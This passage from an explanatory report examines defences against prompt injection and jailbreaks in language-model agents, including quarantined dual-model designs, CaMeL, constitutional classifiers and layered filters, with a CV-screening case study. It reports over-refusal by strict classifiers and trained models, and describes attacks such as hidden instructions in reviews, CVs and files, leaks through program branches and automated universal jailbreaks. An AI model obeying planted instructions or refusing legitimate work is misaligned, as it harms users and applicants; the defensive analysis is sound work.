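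The quarantined model can send several values at once, in a list or an object, if each has one of the four types. Lists must be short to prevent what the paper calls decoding attacks. For instance, a list of 500 numbers could encode a 500-character message, one number per character.

A single number could cause the same problem. The paper's general definition allows any integer, and a 100-digit integer can carry about as much information as a 50-character string. The privileged model would have to decode the number and obey the result, which is unlikely, but the type alone doesn't rule it out. Limiting every number to a range prevents this.

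Jacob and colleagues built three agents, models that carry out tasks by using tools, and compared each with an undefended version.

The shopping agent looks for a product that matches a user's request on WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million products. WebShop has no customer reviews, so the researchers generated some with GPT-4o. For each attack, they edited one review of the right product to include an instruction to leave the page and buy something else. In the defended version, the quarantined model reads each review and returns two integers from 0 to 10, rating how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant it is. The privileged model sees the median of each rating and the number of reviews.

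The median limits what one hostile review can do. If five reviews have support scores of 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9, the median is 8 and the mean is 8.2. If an attacker turns one of the 9s into a 0, the median is still 8, but the mean falls to 6.4.

The calendar agent arranges a meeting by email. The researchers created calendars for 200 fictional people, grouped the people into 100 pairs, and put a marker phrase in every event description to represent private information. In the attacks, the other person's emails asked for the user's calendar data. In the defended version, the quarantined model turns the email thread into a list of suggested times, each from a predefined set of slots. The privileged model compares these times with the user's calendar, and a separate model that never sees the thread drafts the reply.

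The bug-fixing agent repairs software using 180 real bug reports from SWE-bench Lite, a programming benchmark. Each attack added a request to create an unrelated file. The quarantined model reads the report and returns the type of bug, the likely size of the fix and a list of suspicious places in the code, each identified by a file number, two line numbers and a label for its role. A planner uses these values and a clean copy of the code to write three repair plans in ordinary language. A quarantined judge, which can read the bug report, returns only the number of the best plan. The privileged model then carries out that plan on another clean copy.

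| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attacks that worked, undefended | Attacks that worked, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

In tests without attacks, the defence did not noticeably reduce task completion for shopping or scheduling, where a few numbers or time slots give the agent most of what it needs. The bug fixer, however, completed about a third fewer tasks. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the privileged model no longer being able to read the written explanation, which is important in real bug reports.

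The attack figures are weaker evidence than they look because the researchers tried only one attack text per agent. They present the zeros as a check on the design's guarantee, which seems right. The guarantee is a better reason to trust the defence than the test runs.

The guarantee doesn't cover false values of a permitted type. Jacob and colleagues exclude such attacks from their threat model, on the grounds that a misled agent is still working on its assigned task. But the harm can be similar. Someone who posts enough hostile reviews can move the median. A false bug report can direct the repair to code that was working. If it also manipulates the judge, it can get the worst of the three plans chosen, though it can't add a fourth.

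Text can also get through in variables that the privileged model cannot read. The calendar agent stores the meeting's description in such a variable and copies it into the calendar entry. The user may read it there, and so may any other assistant with access to her calendar.

The design also requires at least two models, and the researchers had to do considerable testing before settling on the values for the bug-fixing agent.

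### Fixing the actions in advance

A developer can also limit the actions themselves. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe several ways to do this, which differ in how much the untrusted text can still influence.

The action-selector pattern is the strictest. The model translates a request into one of a set of predefined actions and never sees the results. For example, a customer-service chatbot might be able to fetch a link to the customer's last order or send them to the password-change page. A hostile instruction in the order records can't influence the model, because the model never reads those records. However, developers have to anticipate every useful action, and the model can't respond to the results.

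The map-reduce pattern lets a model read untrusted documents, but only one at a time. Suppose an assistant has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A separate model call reads each file and answers yes or no to whether it is an invoice. Ordinary software collects the files marked "yes", and another model writes and sends the email. An instruction in one file can't make the assistant search for other files or send them elsewhere.

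An attacker can still get a malicious file marked as an invoice. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that the attacker could also do this by submitting a real invoice, so the injection adds little. That is a sensible way to judge the remaining risk, but it assumes that the model writing the email can't read the files. If it reads them to write a covering note, it takes in the untrusted free text that the design was meant to keep out.

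In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model writes its list of actions before it reads anything untrusted. If an assistant uses this pattern to email a schedule to the user's boss, a hostile calendar entry can change only the body of the email.

The protection is even weaker if the planned actions are broad. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a file assistant that commits to using only a search command and a move command. An injection could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive, because the plan fixes only the commands, and the injection can control which files they apply to and where those files go.

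### Tracking where a value came from

The dual-model design has a similar weakness. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model plans the steps correctly without reading the notes. The quarantined model reads the notes to find the address, but an instruction hidden in them makes it return the attacker's address. The privileged model passes that address on unread, and the document goes to the attacker.

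A schema doesn't help here, because the attacker's address is a valid email address. The system also needs to track where the address came from.

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues presented in a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, tracks where each value came from and who may read it. Willison (2025) explains how it works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and records this information in tags, called capabilities, that it attaches to every value. A value computed from other values inherits their history, so an address extracted from an untrusted email is untrusted too.

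Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. For example, the policy might allow an email to be sent automatically only if the user already trusts the address. Otherwise, the system can ask her to approve the email.

The quarantined model only has to extract information, so it can be small enough to run on the user's own computer. The company that supplies the privileged model then never receives the contents of the user's email.

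CaMeL's developers acknowledge that it doesn't fully solve prompt injection. Someone has to write and maintain the policies, and a user who is asked for approval too often may start accepting requests without reading them. Willison still considered it the first credible defence he had seen that didn't rely on adding more AI.

### What the tracking costs

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) measured how much CaMeL's policies reduce performance on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants attacks in the data an assistant reads. They also tested their own agent, Randori, which tracks information in a similar way. Each agent attempted each of the 16 tasks three times without an attack.

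| Agent | Tasks completed with GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed with MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policies | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| CaMeL with policies | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Randori | 75.0% | 64.6% |
| Randori without endorsement | not tested | 54.2% |

CaMeL's policies stopped every attack in the runs that finished, but nearly halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed. Without the policies, attacks succeeded in only 5 of 622 finished runs. This is partly because in 97 of the 144 pairings of task and attack, the attack needed an action that the plan would never contain. Committing to a plan before reading the data is usually enough to stop those attacks.

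One task required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two runs without policies, CaMeL's privileged model wrote a program that could perform any action described in the file, and the attacker's instructions succeeded. A plan written in advance gives little protection if the file's contents determine the actions.

These figures come from the developers of a competing agent, and CaMeL's margins of error exceed 20 percentage points because there were so few tasks. But another system showed a similar loss. TypeGuard, which uses a programming language's type system to enforce comparable policies, fell from 15 to 8 completed tasks out of 21 on AgentDojo's workplace-messaging tasks. CaMeL completed 7 of the same 21 with its policies on. Many of the tasks require an assistant to act on untrusted information, which a strict policy is meant to prevent.

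Randori makes exceptions explicit. Its privileged model can endorse a particular piece of untrusted data when it writes the plan, before it reads any of that data. Without endorsement, Randori couldn't complete tasks such as paying a bill from a file.

Across three models, attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs with endorsement enabled. Both involved the same task, in which the user asks the agent to make a payment specified in a text file whose contents the attacker has replaced. The agent would have to recognise that the payment request itself was suspicious in order to refuse. The same kind of attack was one of two that succeeded in CaMeL's own evaluation, and CaMeL's developers consider it outside their threat model. Blocking all payments based on files would stop the attack, but it would also stop the agent from doing what the user asked.

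### Leaks through permitted values

Tracking can also miss information that a program reveals through its choices. Suppose a program sends "1" if a candidate's private file mentions an illness and "0" if it doesn't. Both messages are constants that contain no private data, but the recipient learns whether the file mentions an illness.

CaMeL guards against some leaks of this kind, but Garby and colleagues found that when a program chooses between two branches, CaMeL tags the values that change on the branch taken and not those that would have changed on the other. A value can therefore depend on a secret and still have a public tag. They also found that CaMeL doesn't track its retry loop, so whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit, and repeated attempts can reveal more.

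*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) examines three versions of a dual-model agent using a proof assistant, which is software that checks each step of a mathematical proof. Each version reads a user's private notes and an attacker's email, asks a quarantined model for an answer, and sends the attacker a message. The paper compares each version with a reference agent that has the same plan but always gets honest answers. A leak counts against the design only if the reference agent doesn't have the same leak.

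Without tags, the quarantined model can leak the notes by copying them into the reply. With tags, a monitor blocks anything computed from the notes. This stops the leak but also blocks the honest reply, because the quarantined model had the notes when it wrote it. In the remaining version, the plan sends one of two public constants depending on the quarantined model's answer. Each message passes the tag check, but the attacker can learn something about the notes from which constant arrives. CaMeL has a strict mode designed to close this channel, but Dongol did not model it.

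A developer can avoid the conflict in the tagged version by giving the quarantined model the notes only when it needs them. A model that reads a CV does not need the recruiter's files or the other applications.

### Later versions of CaMeL

Several papers from 2026 adapt CaMeL or the dual-model design to other settings. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the dual-model split to agents that operate a computer. Its design protects the agent's choice of actions, but the paper notes that hostile content can still influence the values a quarantined model returns. It replaces CaMeL's policies with restrictions on how the system can call the quarantined model and redundant checks inside that model.

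CaMeL's policies apply at particular moments and can't easily express rules about a whole run. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds a logic for such rules, including requirements that something eventually happens. For example, a rule for a recruitment system might require that every applicant eventually gets an answer.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to groups of agents that work together. Untrusted data can still steer the system from one planned branch to another, and the extension inherits the tracking gap that Garby and colleagues found.

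None of these systems checks whether a permitted value is true. They limit what an attacker can do with a false one.

### The CV assistant rebuilt

The company can now rebuild its CV assistant without the summary. Before anyone opens a CV, the recruiter settles the criteria. A privileged model may help by drafting them from the job advert, which the company wrote itself. A separate call to a quarantined model then reads each CV, with no tools and no access to the other applications. It returns this form:

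```json
{
  "payroll_years": 6,
  "team_lead_years": 2,
  "software_experience": "no",
  "licence_claimed": "yes"
}
```

Each of the two number fields can hold a whole number from 0 to 50, or null if the CV doesn't give one. The other two fields can be "yes", "no" or "not_stated". The form can be filled in 24,336 ways, so it can carry just under 15 bits. Ordinary code checks the ranges again, in case the engine doesn't enforce them.

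Code now sets the score and the decision instead of the model. It gives five points for each year in payroll, to a maximum of 50 points, and ten for each year as a team lead, to a maximum of 30. Experience with the advertised software adds 20. The code also checks the licensing register, using a licence number that the applicant entered separately and that no model reads. It recommends an interview for anyone with a confirmed licence and at least 60 points, rejects anyone with fewer than 30, and holds the rest. The candidate above gets 50 points and a "hold". If the form contains only null and "not_stated", a person reads the CV.

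The recruiter sees an applicant number, the score and a fixed sentence built from the form. To compare two candidates, the code can subtract one candidate's number of years from the other's, as in a design by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues. Interview invitations go to the address the applicant confirmed when registering, so an instruction in a CV can't redirect them.

| What an attacker wants | Original assistant | Rebuilt assistant |
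|---|---|---|
| To send the recruiter a message in the summary | Possible | Blocked, because the summary is gone |
| To make a later model ignore other candidates | Possible if that model reads the summary | Blocked, because no later model receives text from a CV |
| To run a script or load an image from the summary | Possible if the page doesn't escape the text | Blocked, because the page shows only fixed wording and checked values |
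| To pass off an unlicensed candidate as licensed | Possible | Blocked if the register is accurate and the licence belongs to the applicant |
| To get a false score | Possible | Still possible through false years or software experience |

The rebuilt form also protects the candidate with epilepsy, because it has no field that could name her condition. A hijacked or misbehaving reader could still encode information in the numbers, but only someone who knew the code could understand it.

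The false score is the most serious attack that remains. Suppose a licensed applicant has two years' experience in payroll, has never led a team and doesn't know the software. An accurate form gives him 10 points and a rejection. But if a hidden instruction makes the reader report 12 years' experience, four of them as team lead, and experience with the software, he gets 100 points and a recommendation to interview.

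His CV can't change anyone else's form, but it can still deprive someone else of an interview. If the company interviews the ten highest scorers, his false 100 pushes the tenth honest candidate off the list. Ten applicants who used the same trick could take all ten places.

The recruiter can catch many of these by reading the ten shortlisted CVs, which is much less work than reading all 200. When she removes a false entry, the next candidate moves up. The reader could also return the line number where it found each fact, as the bug-fixing agent does for code, and the page could show her that line of the CV. A claim of 12 years with no supporting line would stand out. This check won't catch an applicant who lies in the visible text of the CV, but that applicant could also deceive a recruiter who used no software.

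### What the recruiter loses

The original summary could give the recruiter details nobody had thought to ask about. A candidate may have helped write the software named in the advert, or run a hospital's payroll during a merger. The form records the first as "yes" and the second as a number of years. It also leaves out a request for wheelchair access, so the company needs to ask about that separately.

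She can no longer ask the assistant an unexpected question, such as which candidates have worked abroad. To answer it, the company would have to add a field, choose its allowed values and run every CV through the reader again. Someone also has to justify the points system. Five points per year may undervalue a person who learned quickly, and the code will apply that mistake to every applicant.

How much information the form loses depends on the job. A few facts may be enough to shortlist candidates for payroll clerk, much as two integers per review were enough for the shopping agent. For a research director, the form could leave out most of what matters, and the company might do better to have people read the CVs.

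A recruiter who wants the summaries back may ask for a "notes" field. The company could show the notes only to her, not to the scoring code or any other model. This would preserve the limits on the software's actions, but the notes could again mislead her or reveal private information. The company would then need a guardrail that can evaluate the notes' content.

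## How well models guard themselves and how well filters guard them

The company can build that guardrail into the model that writes the notes, or it can add a filter that reads them afterwards. Neither offers a guarantee like the one a mask gives for "decision", so the company has to compare failure rates, which depend heavily on how hard the testers tried to cause a failure.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

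Safety training makes a model more likely to refuse harmful requests. A hostile CV is a different problem because "recommend this candidate" is a harmless instruction that comes from the wrong person. Developers therefore also train models to rank instructions by their source, an ordering they call an instruction hierarchy. OpenAI ranks the system message highest, then the application developer's message, then the user's. Text that a tool returns, such as a web page or a CV, ranks lowest.

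Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express the rule as a set of acceptable responses that can shrink with each instruction:

$$R_i=\begin{cases}R_{i-1}\cap K_i & \text{if the two sets overlap}\\ R_{i-1} & \text{if they do not}\end{cases}$$

Here $R_0$ contains every possible response, and $K_i$ contains the responses that satisfy the source ranked $i$-th. The model follows an instruction if some response can satisfy both it and everything ranked above it, and otherwise ignores it.

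Suppose the company's prompt says that the notes must not recommend a decision, and the recruiter asks for two sentences. The model can follow both instructions. If a line in the CV tells the model to recommend an interview, the model should ignore it because it conflicts with the company's rule. But a line that tells the model to call the candidate an outstanding communicator conflicts with neither instruction. Read literally, the formula requires the model to obey that line, unless the company's prompt also tells it to ignore instructions in CVs.

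Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini on such conflicts with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses. A second model wrote the hostile messages and adjusted them as GPT-5-Mini improved. A short program graded each response, so there was no judge model to fool. In one group of exercises, GPT-5-Mini had to find a city name in a message and return it from a fixed list, much like filling in an enumerated field.

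After the training, the model kept to its higher-ranked instructions in 88.2% of cases against adaptive human attackers, up from 63.8%. When the system message contained a safety policy, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. The training also lowered the rate at which the model's chat answers beat those of an older OpenAI model, from 71% to 66%.

These are large improvements, but human attackers still succeeded in about one case in eight. Training can also make a model refuse too much. Anthropic reports that on cybersecurity tests in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also turns down more legitimate ones.

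### Why training changes the odds without creating a boundary

A language model computes a score $z_v$ for each token $v$ in its vocabulary $V$ and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p(v\mid x)=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u\in V}e^{z_u}}$$

Softmax computes each token's probability from an exponential, which is always positive, so training can make a forbidden answer very unlikely but not impossible. A mask sets the probability of a forbidden label to exactly zero.

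A model's tiny probability of obeying hidden instructions may not stay tiny, because it depends on the input $x$, and the applicant writes part of $x$. Suppose a trained model obeys hidden instructions in only 0.1% of a large collection of hostile CVs. It might still obey one particular wording 60% of the time, and an attacker who finds that wording can keep using it.

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites several evaluations of commercial models and describes the instruction priority that models learn in training as a brittle control boundary. According to the paper, this is because a model can internally give more weight to a user's request than to the system message that should override it.

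Developers also mark untrusted text, for example by putting a CV between tags and telling the model to treat everything inside as data. Microsoft calls its version "spotlighting" and uses it alongside a detection product called Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Marking helps the model tell where text came from, but the tags are just more tokens in the same sequence. Even if the software prevents applicants from forging a tag, the model's training determines how much the real tags affect its output.

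### The inherently confusable deputy

David C of the National Cyber Security Centre bases his argument on a comparison with SQL, the language programs use to query databases. If a website pastes a visitor's text into an SQL command, the text can change what the command does. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the text out of the command.

A language model has no built-in way to separate instructions from data. A company's prompt and an applicant's CV, for example, form one sequence, and the model predicts the next token from all of it. David C sees training, marking and detection as attempts to impose that separation. He concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

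He suggests treating the model as a "confused deputy" instead, meaning a program that an attacker tricks into using permissions the attacker lacks. For instance, an applicant can't book an interview, but an assistant with access to the calendar can. If a line in the applicant's CV gets the assistant to book one, the applicant has in effect used the assistant's permissions.

Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, for example by making it check whether the person behind a request is allowed to make it. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because he thinks developers can make attacks less likely and less damaging but can't remove the confusion.

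His most important advice is to limit the system's actions with ordinary code. He endorses a rule from Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. While the CV assistant reads an application, it should be able to do no more than the applicant could, so it shouldn't be able to open other candidates' files or send email from the company's account.

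David C recommends marking untrusted text to add an obstacle for attackers, but warns against any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. He also advises logging enough to spot suspicious activity, including failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works. If a system can't tolerate the risk that remains, he says, it may not be a good use for a language model.

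David C's argument shows that training provides no guarantee, but it doesn't show how often a trained model will fail. Optimists about training mostly rely on low failure rates. In a comment quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), Anthropic's Boris Cherny called Claude Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully". The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* goes further in its headline, but the article also notes OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved. A company could accept David C's account of how models work and still decide that the failure rate is low enough for sorting CVs.

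### Phrase lists, classifiers and judges

A filter examines the text going into or coming out of a model without changing the model itself. The simplest kind is a phrase list. David C advises against relying on one to catch injections because attackers can reword them.

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples and scores each text by how likely it is to be harmful. The developer chooses a threshold and blocks any text that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more innocent text, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate.

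A judge model, such as the output check in GOV.UK Chat, works from written instructions, so its owner can change the rules by editing a prompt, whereas a classifier needs new training examples. But a judge is often larger and more expensive to run.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how to train classifiers from written rules. Their "constitution" lists categories of permitted and forbidden content. A language model writes examples for each category, and further steps translate and reword them for variety. One classifier checks the user's request, and another scores the answer as the guarded model writes it and can stop it partway through.

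The permitted categories help prevent false alarms. For the recruiter's notes, the company could forbid details of an applicant's health but permit requests for adjustments at the interview. The training examples would then teach the classifier to block a mention of epilepsy and allow a request for wheelchair access.

Sharma and colleagues also built three judges by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet different prompts. The trained classifiers blocked more jailbreaks than any of the judges, and they increased refusals and computation the least.

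### The first test of constitutional classifiers

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to stop users from extracting information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They were mainly concerned with universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly all questions in a subject, because someone without expertise would need answers to many questions to use such information.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and estimates that 183 took an active part and spent more than 3,000 hours in total. Participants tried to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all of them. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards.

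None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, although nine contained answers to more than six. One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the classifier had raised an alarm, and a software error had then let up to 128 more tokens through.

The guarded system was also far too strict to use, refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. An equally strict filter on the CV assistant would block about 4,400 of every 10,000 notes.

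Anthropic then trained a more practical version, this time only for chemical weapons. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic tested this version only with automated tests, in which it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to below 5%. The thousands of hours of human attacks were on the earlier, strict version, so they don't show how well the practical version resists human attackers.

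Sharma and colleagues also compared safety training with classifiers on a sample of prompts from the human test:

| Protection | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and an input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training, an input classifier and an output classifier | 0.5% |

The classifiers clearly helped much more than safety training on these prompts. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to safety training, because participants often made the questions look innocent to get past the classifiers. That probably also explains why only 16% worked on the unprotected model.

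### Cheaper classifiers and new attacks

Further testing showed that some harmful answers look innocent unless the checker also sees the question, a problem similar to the one Glukhov and colleagues described with private codes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced separate checks of questions and answers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the two together.

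This was more accurate but used 50% more compute, so a lighter first stage was added to pass only suspicious exchanges to the main classifier. In the latest version, the first stage is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of numbers the guarded model has already produced while writing its answer. The probe uses almost no extra compute and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the main classifier.

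Attackers now had eight questions. In the table, an attack counts as a serious failure if it got useful answers to more than five of them.

| System | Serious failures | Attack queries | Failures per million queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 0.038% | 150 |
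| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two-stage version with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The reduction in cost is impressive, and a refusal rate of 0.05% would mean five blocked notes in 10,000. There is only weak evidence that the last version is more robust than the two before it, because that evidence rests on one failure. If that version had the same failure rate as the two-stage version without a probe, 198,000 queries would produce 1.7 failures on average, and testers would find one or none about 48% of the time.

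Nobody in the last test, which took an estimated 1,736 hours, found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions. Neither did the paid testers who attacked the two-stage version without a probe. But Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

A month later, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) what they believe is the first fully automated attack to produce universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. The attack needs no access to the classifiers' internal workings. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) then tested it with 25 harmful biology questions on three Claude models. Between 92% and 100% of attempts got past the latest deployed classifier, and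 the models lost less than 5% of their capability.

The earlier human tests still suggest that the classifiers stop most people who attack by hand, and most would-be attackers probably have neither the skill nor the resources for an automated attack. But the tests gave little indication of what a well-resourced attacker could do. As David C suggests, logging may help, because an attack that takes many attempts can trigger many alarms before it succeeds, but someone has to investigate the alarms and be able to connect them to the same attacker.

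### Why a fixed test set overstates robustness

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) defeated 12 published defences, with attack success rates above 90% against most of them. The papers introducing most of these defences had reported almost no successful attacks.

A gap this large is possible because an attacker can search for an attack that works and reuse it, while a fixed test set counts each attack once. Suppose a filter for the CV assistant blocks 990 of 1,000 recorded attacks, a failure rate of 1%. An attacker might find one of the ten that got through, or a wording that isn't on the list. If they keep using it, their success rate from then on could be close to 100%, even though the filter still blocks 99% of the recorded attacks.

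The recorded attacks also target earlier systems, and the filter's developers may have trained it on the same attacks or very similar ones. The filter can then score well by recognising familiar attacks, even if it would miss new ones. This is less of a problem for filters that face only ordinary mistakes, because those don't change in response to the filter.

### GuardrailAgent and its test adversary

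One response is a filter that keeps learning. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that collects known jailbreaks and summaries of research papers about them, then compares new requests with this material. A second check compares the model's answers with examples of harmful answers. If the first check misses an attack and the second catches it, the system adds the attack to its collection.

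GuardrailAgent detected 93.9% of jailbreaks when it guarded ChatGLM3-6B, a small open model, while the filter model Llama Guard 4 detected 72.0%. GuardrailAgent wrongly flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless requests, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. GuardrailAgent's two checks together take about ten seconds, which would be acceptable for processing CVs but slow for a chatbot.

The learning works on repeated attacks. Starting with an empty collection, the system reached an average detection rate of 80% after about 90 hostile prompts. But it can learn only from attacks that its second check catches. That check caught only 15.9% of the jailbreaks that got past the first check and produced harmful answers, so the system would have learned nothing from about five in six of them.

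Chang and colleagues claim that GuardrailAgent is also robust against adaptive adversaries, and they tested two kinds. The first added one of five stock prompt-injection endings to each jailbreak. The first check detected 85.9% to 93.1% of these jailbreaks, depending on the ending. The endings came from earlier research and didn't change in response to the defence, so this was really another fixed test set.

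The second adversary replaced words with synonyms until a prompt no longer looked similar to the stored examples. Only 1.4% of the altered prompts led to a successful jailbreak, compared with 4.9% of the originals. Chang and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the changes may have weakened the attacks. An adaptive adversary would notice the lower success rate and go back to the original prompts, so 4.9% is a better minimum estimate of how often they would succeed.

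The adversary was weak because it attacked only the system's similarity check, stopped once it got past that check, and didn't use the system's final verdict to improve its prompts. GuardrailAgent was also less effective against two kinds of jailbreak that an attacking model refines step by step, detecting between 70% and 91% of them. The attacking model adapted these jailbreaks to the guarded model, not to GuardrailAgent.

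The main test was fairly easy too. Chang and colleagues chose three old models to guard because their built-in protection was weak, which made the filter's effect easier to see. Some of the attack types in the test also appeared in GuardrailAgent's starting collection. The results are good evidence that GuardrailAgent recognises known kinds of jailbreak better than the other filters tested, but weak evidence of how well it would stop an attacker who studies it.

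### How robust models are in 2026

Some developers now publish attack success rates in a system card, a report on the tests they ran on a new model. Anthropic includes prompt injection in its card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from a benchmark of indirect injections:

| Model | Attacks that worked within 1 attempt | Attacks that worked within 15 attempts |
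|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | not quoted | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | not quoted | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | not quoted | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | not quoted | 20.0% |

The large differences between companies suggest that training matters a great deal. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5, at 20.8%, so newer models aren't always much more robust. Anthropic published the comparison and its own model came first, so an independent test would be more convincing.

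The number of attempts matters as much as the model. If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of working, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be:

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% within ten and 99% within 100. The real figures rise more slowly, probably because attacks succeed easily on some tasks and almost never on others. A company therefore can't judge from a single-attempt rate how well the system will hold up against a persistent attacker.

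Attack success rates also vary with what the model is doing. According to VentureBeat, no attack on Claude Opus 4.6 worked in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts worked without extra safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

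Another VentureBeat article reports a single-attempt rate of 7.03% for Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards. This is worse than the result for Opus 4.6, but the cause may be a harder test rather than a weaker model, so comparisons are safest within a single benchmark.

The Decoder reports a recent test of Opus 5 in a web browser in which no attacks succeeded across 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of similar ones, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. That limit doesn't apply to scenarios chosen by an attacker, because they aren't a random sample.

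A lower attack success rate could still substantially reduce the company's expected losses. An earlier example assumed that 30% of attacks on the CV assistant succeed, which gave a minimum expected loss of £30,000 a year. At 2.0%, the rate for Opus 5 within 15 attempts, the minimum would be £2,000 a year.

But the benchmark rate may not apply to the company's notes. Prompt-injection tests usually count an attack as successful if the model does something clearly unwanted, such as sending data to a stranger. An applicant may need only a slightly warmer description than the CV deserves. This could be easier to cause, and it would be hard for a filter to catch because the same words would be acceptable in the notes on a better candidate. To find out how often this happens, the company would have to plant instructions in test CVs and compare the notes with those for the same CVs without the instructions.

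## Whether several guardrails together close the gap

Since neither safety training nor a filter is reliable alone, the company might use both and add a second filter or a judge. Security engineers call this defence in depth. An attack then has to get past every layer, and the chance of that depends on how many attacks each layer stops and whether the layers miss the same ones.

### The arithmetic of layers

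Suppose two filters check the assistant's notes, and each misses 5% of the bad ones. If their misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, then 5% × 5% = 0.25% of the bad notes get past both.

Suppose the second filter misses 80% of the notes that got past the first. The share that gets past both is then 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04, or 4%. The second filter's overall miss rate can still be 5%, so testing each filter separately wouldn't show that they miss mostly the same notes.

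Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relationship for two layers that check the same text. If the layers miss shares $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, then:

$$P(\text{both miss})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The usual argument for layering guardrails rests on the assumption that $\rho$ is zero. In the 4% example, $\rho$ is about 0.79. Even a correlation of 0.1 would nearly triple the joint miss rate, from 0.25% to 0.73%.

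The assumption that guardrails fail independently matters more as layers are added. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, the rate is still one in ten.

*CivicShield* (2026), a proposed seven-layer design for government chatbots, shows how the argument works in practice. It takes estimated bypass rates for four of its layers and multiplies them:

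$$0.30\times 0.15\times 0.20\times 0.05=0.00045=0.045\%$$

The paper then concedes that failures of the three layers that analyse meaning are likely to be correlated. The last factor, for human review, also depends on the others, because reviewers mostly see the conversations that the automated layers escalate. If an attack that gets past those layers never reaches a reviewer, the last factor is 1 instead of 0.05, and the result is 20 times higher, at 0.9%.

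An attacker can also try more than once. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) gives the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts against $n$ layers that each fail with probability $p$:

$$1-(1-p^n)^N$$

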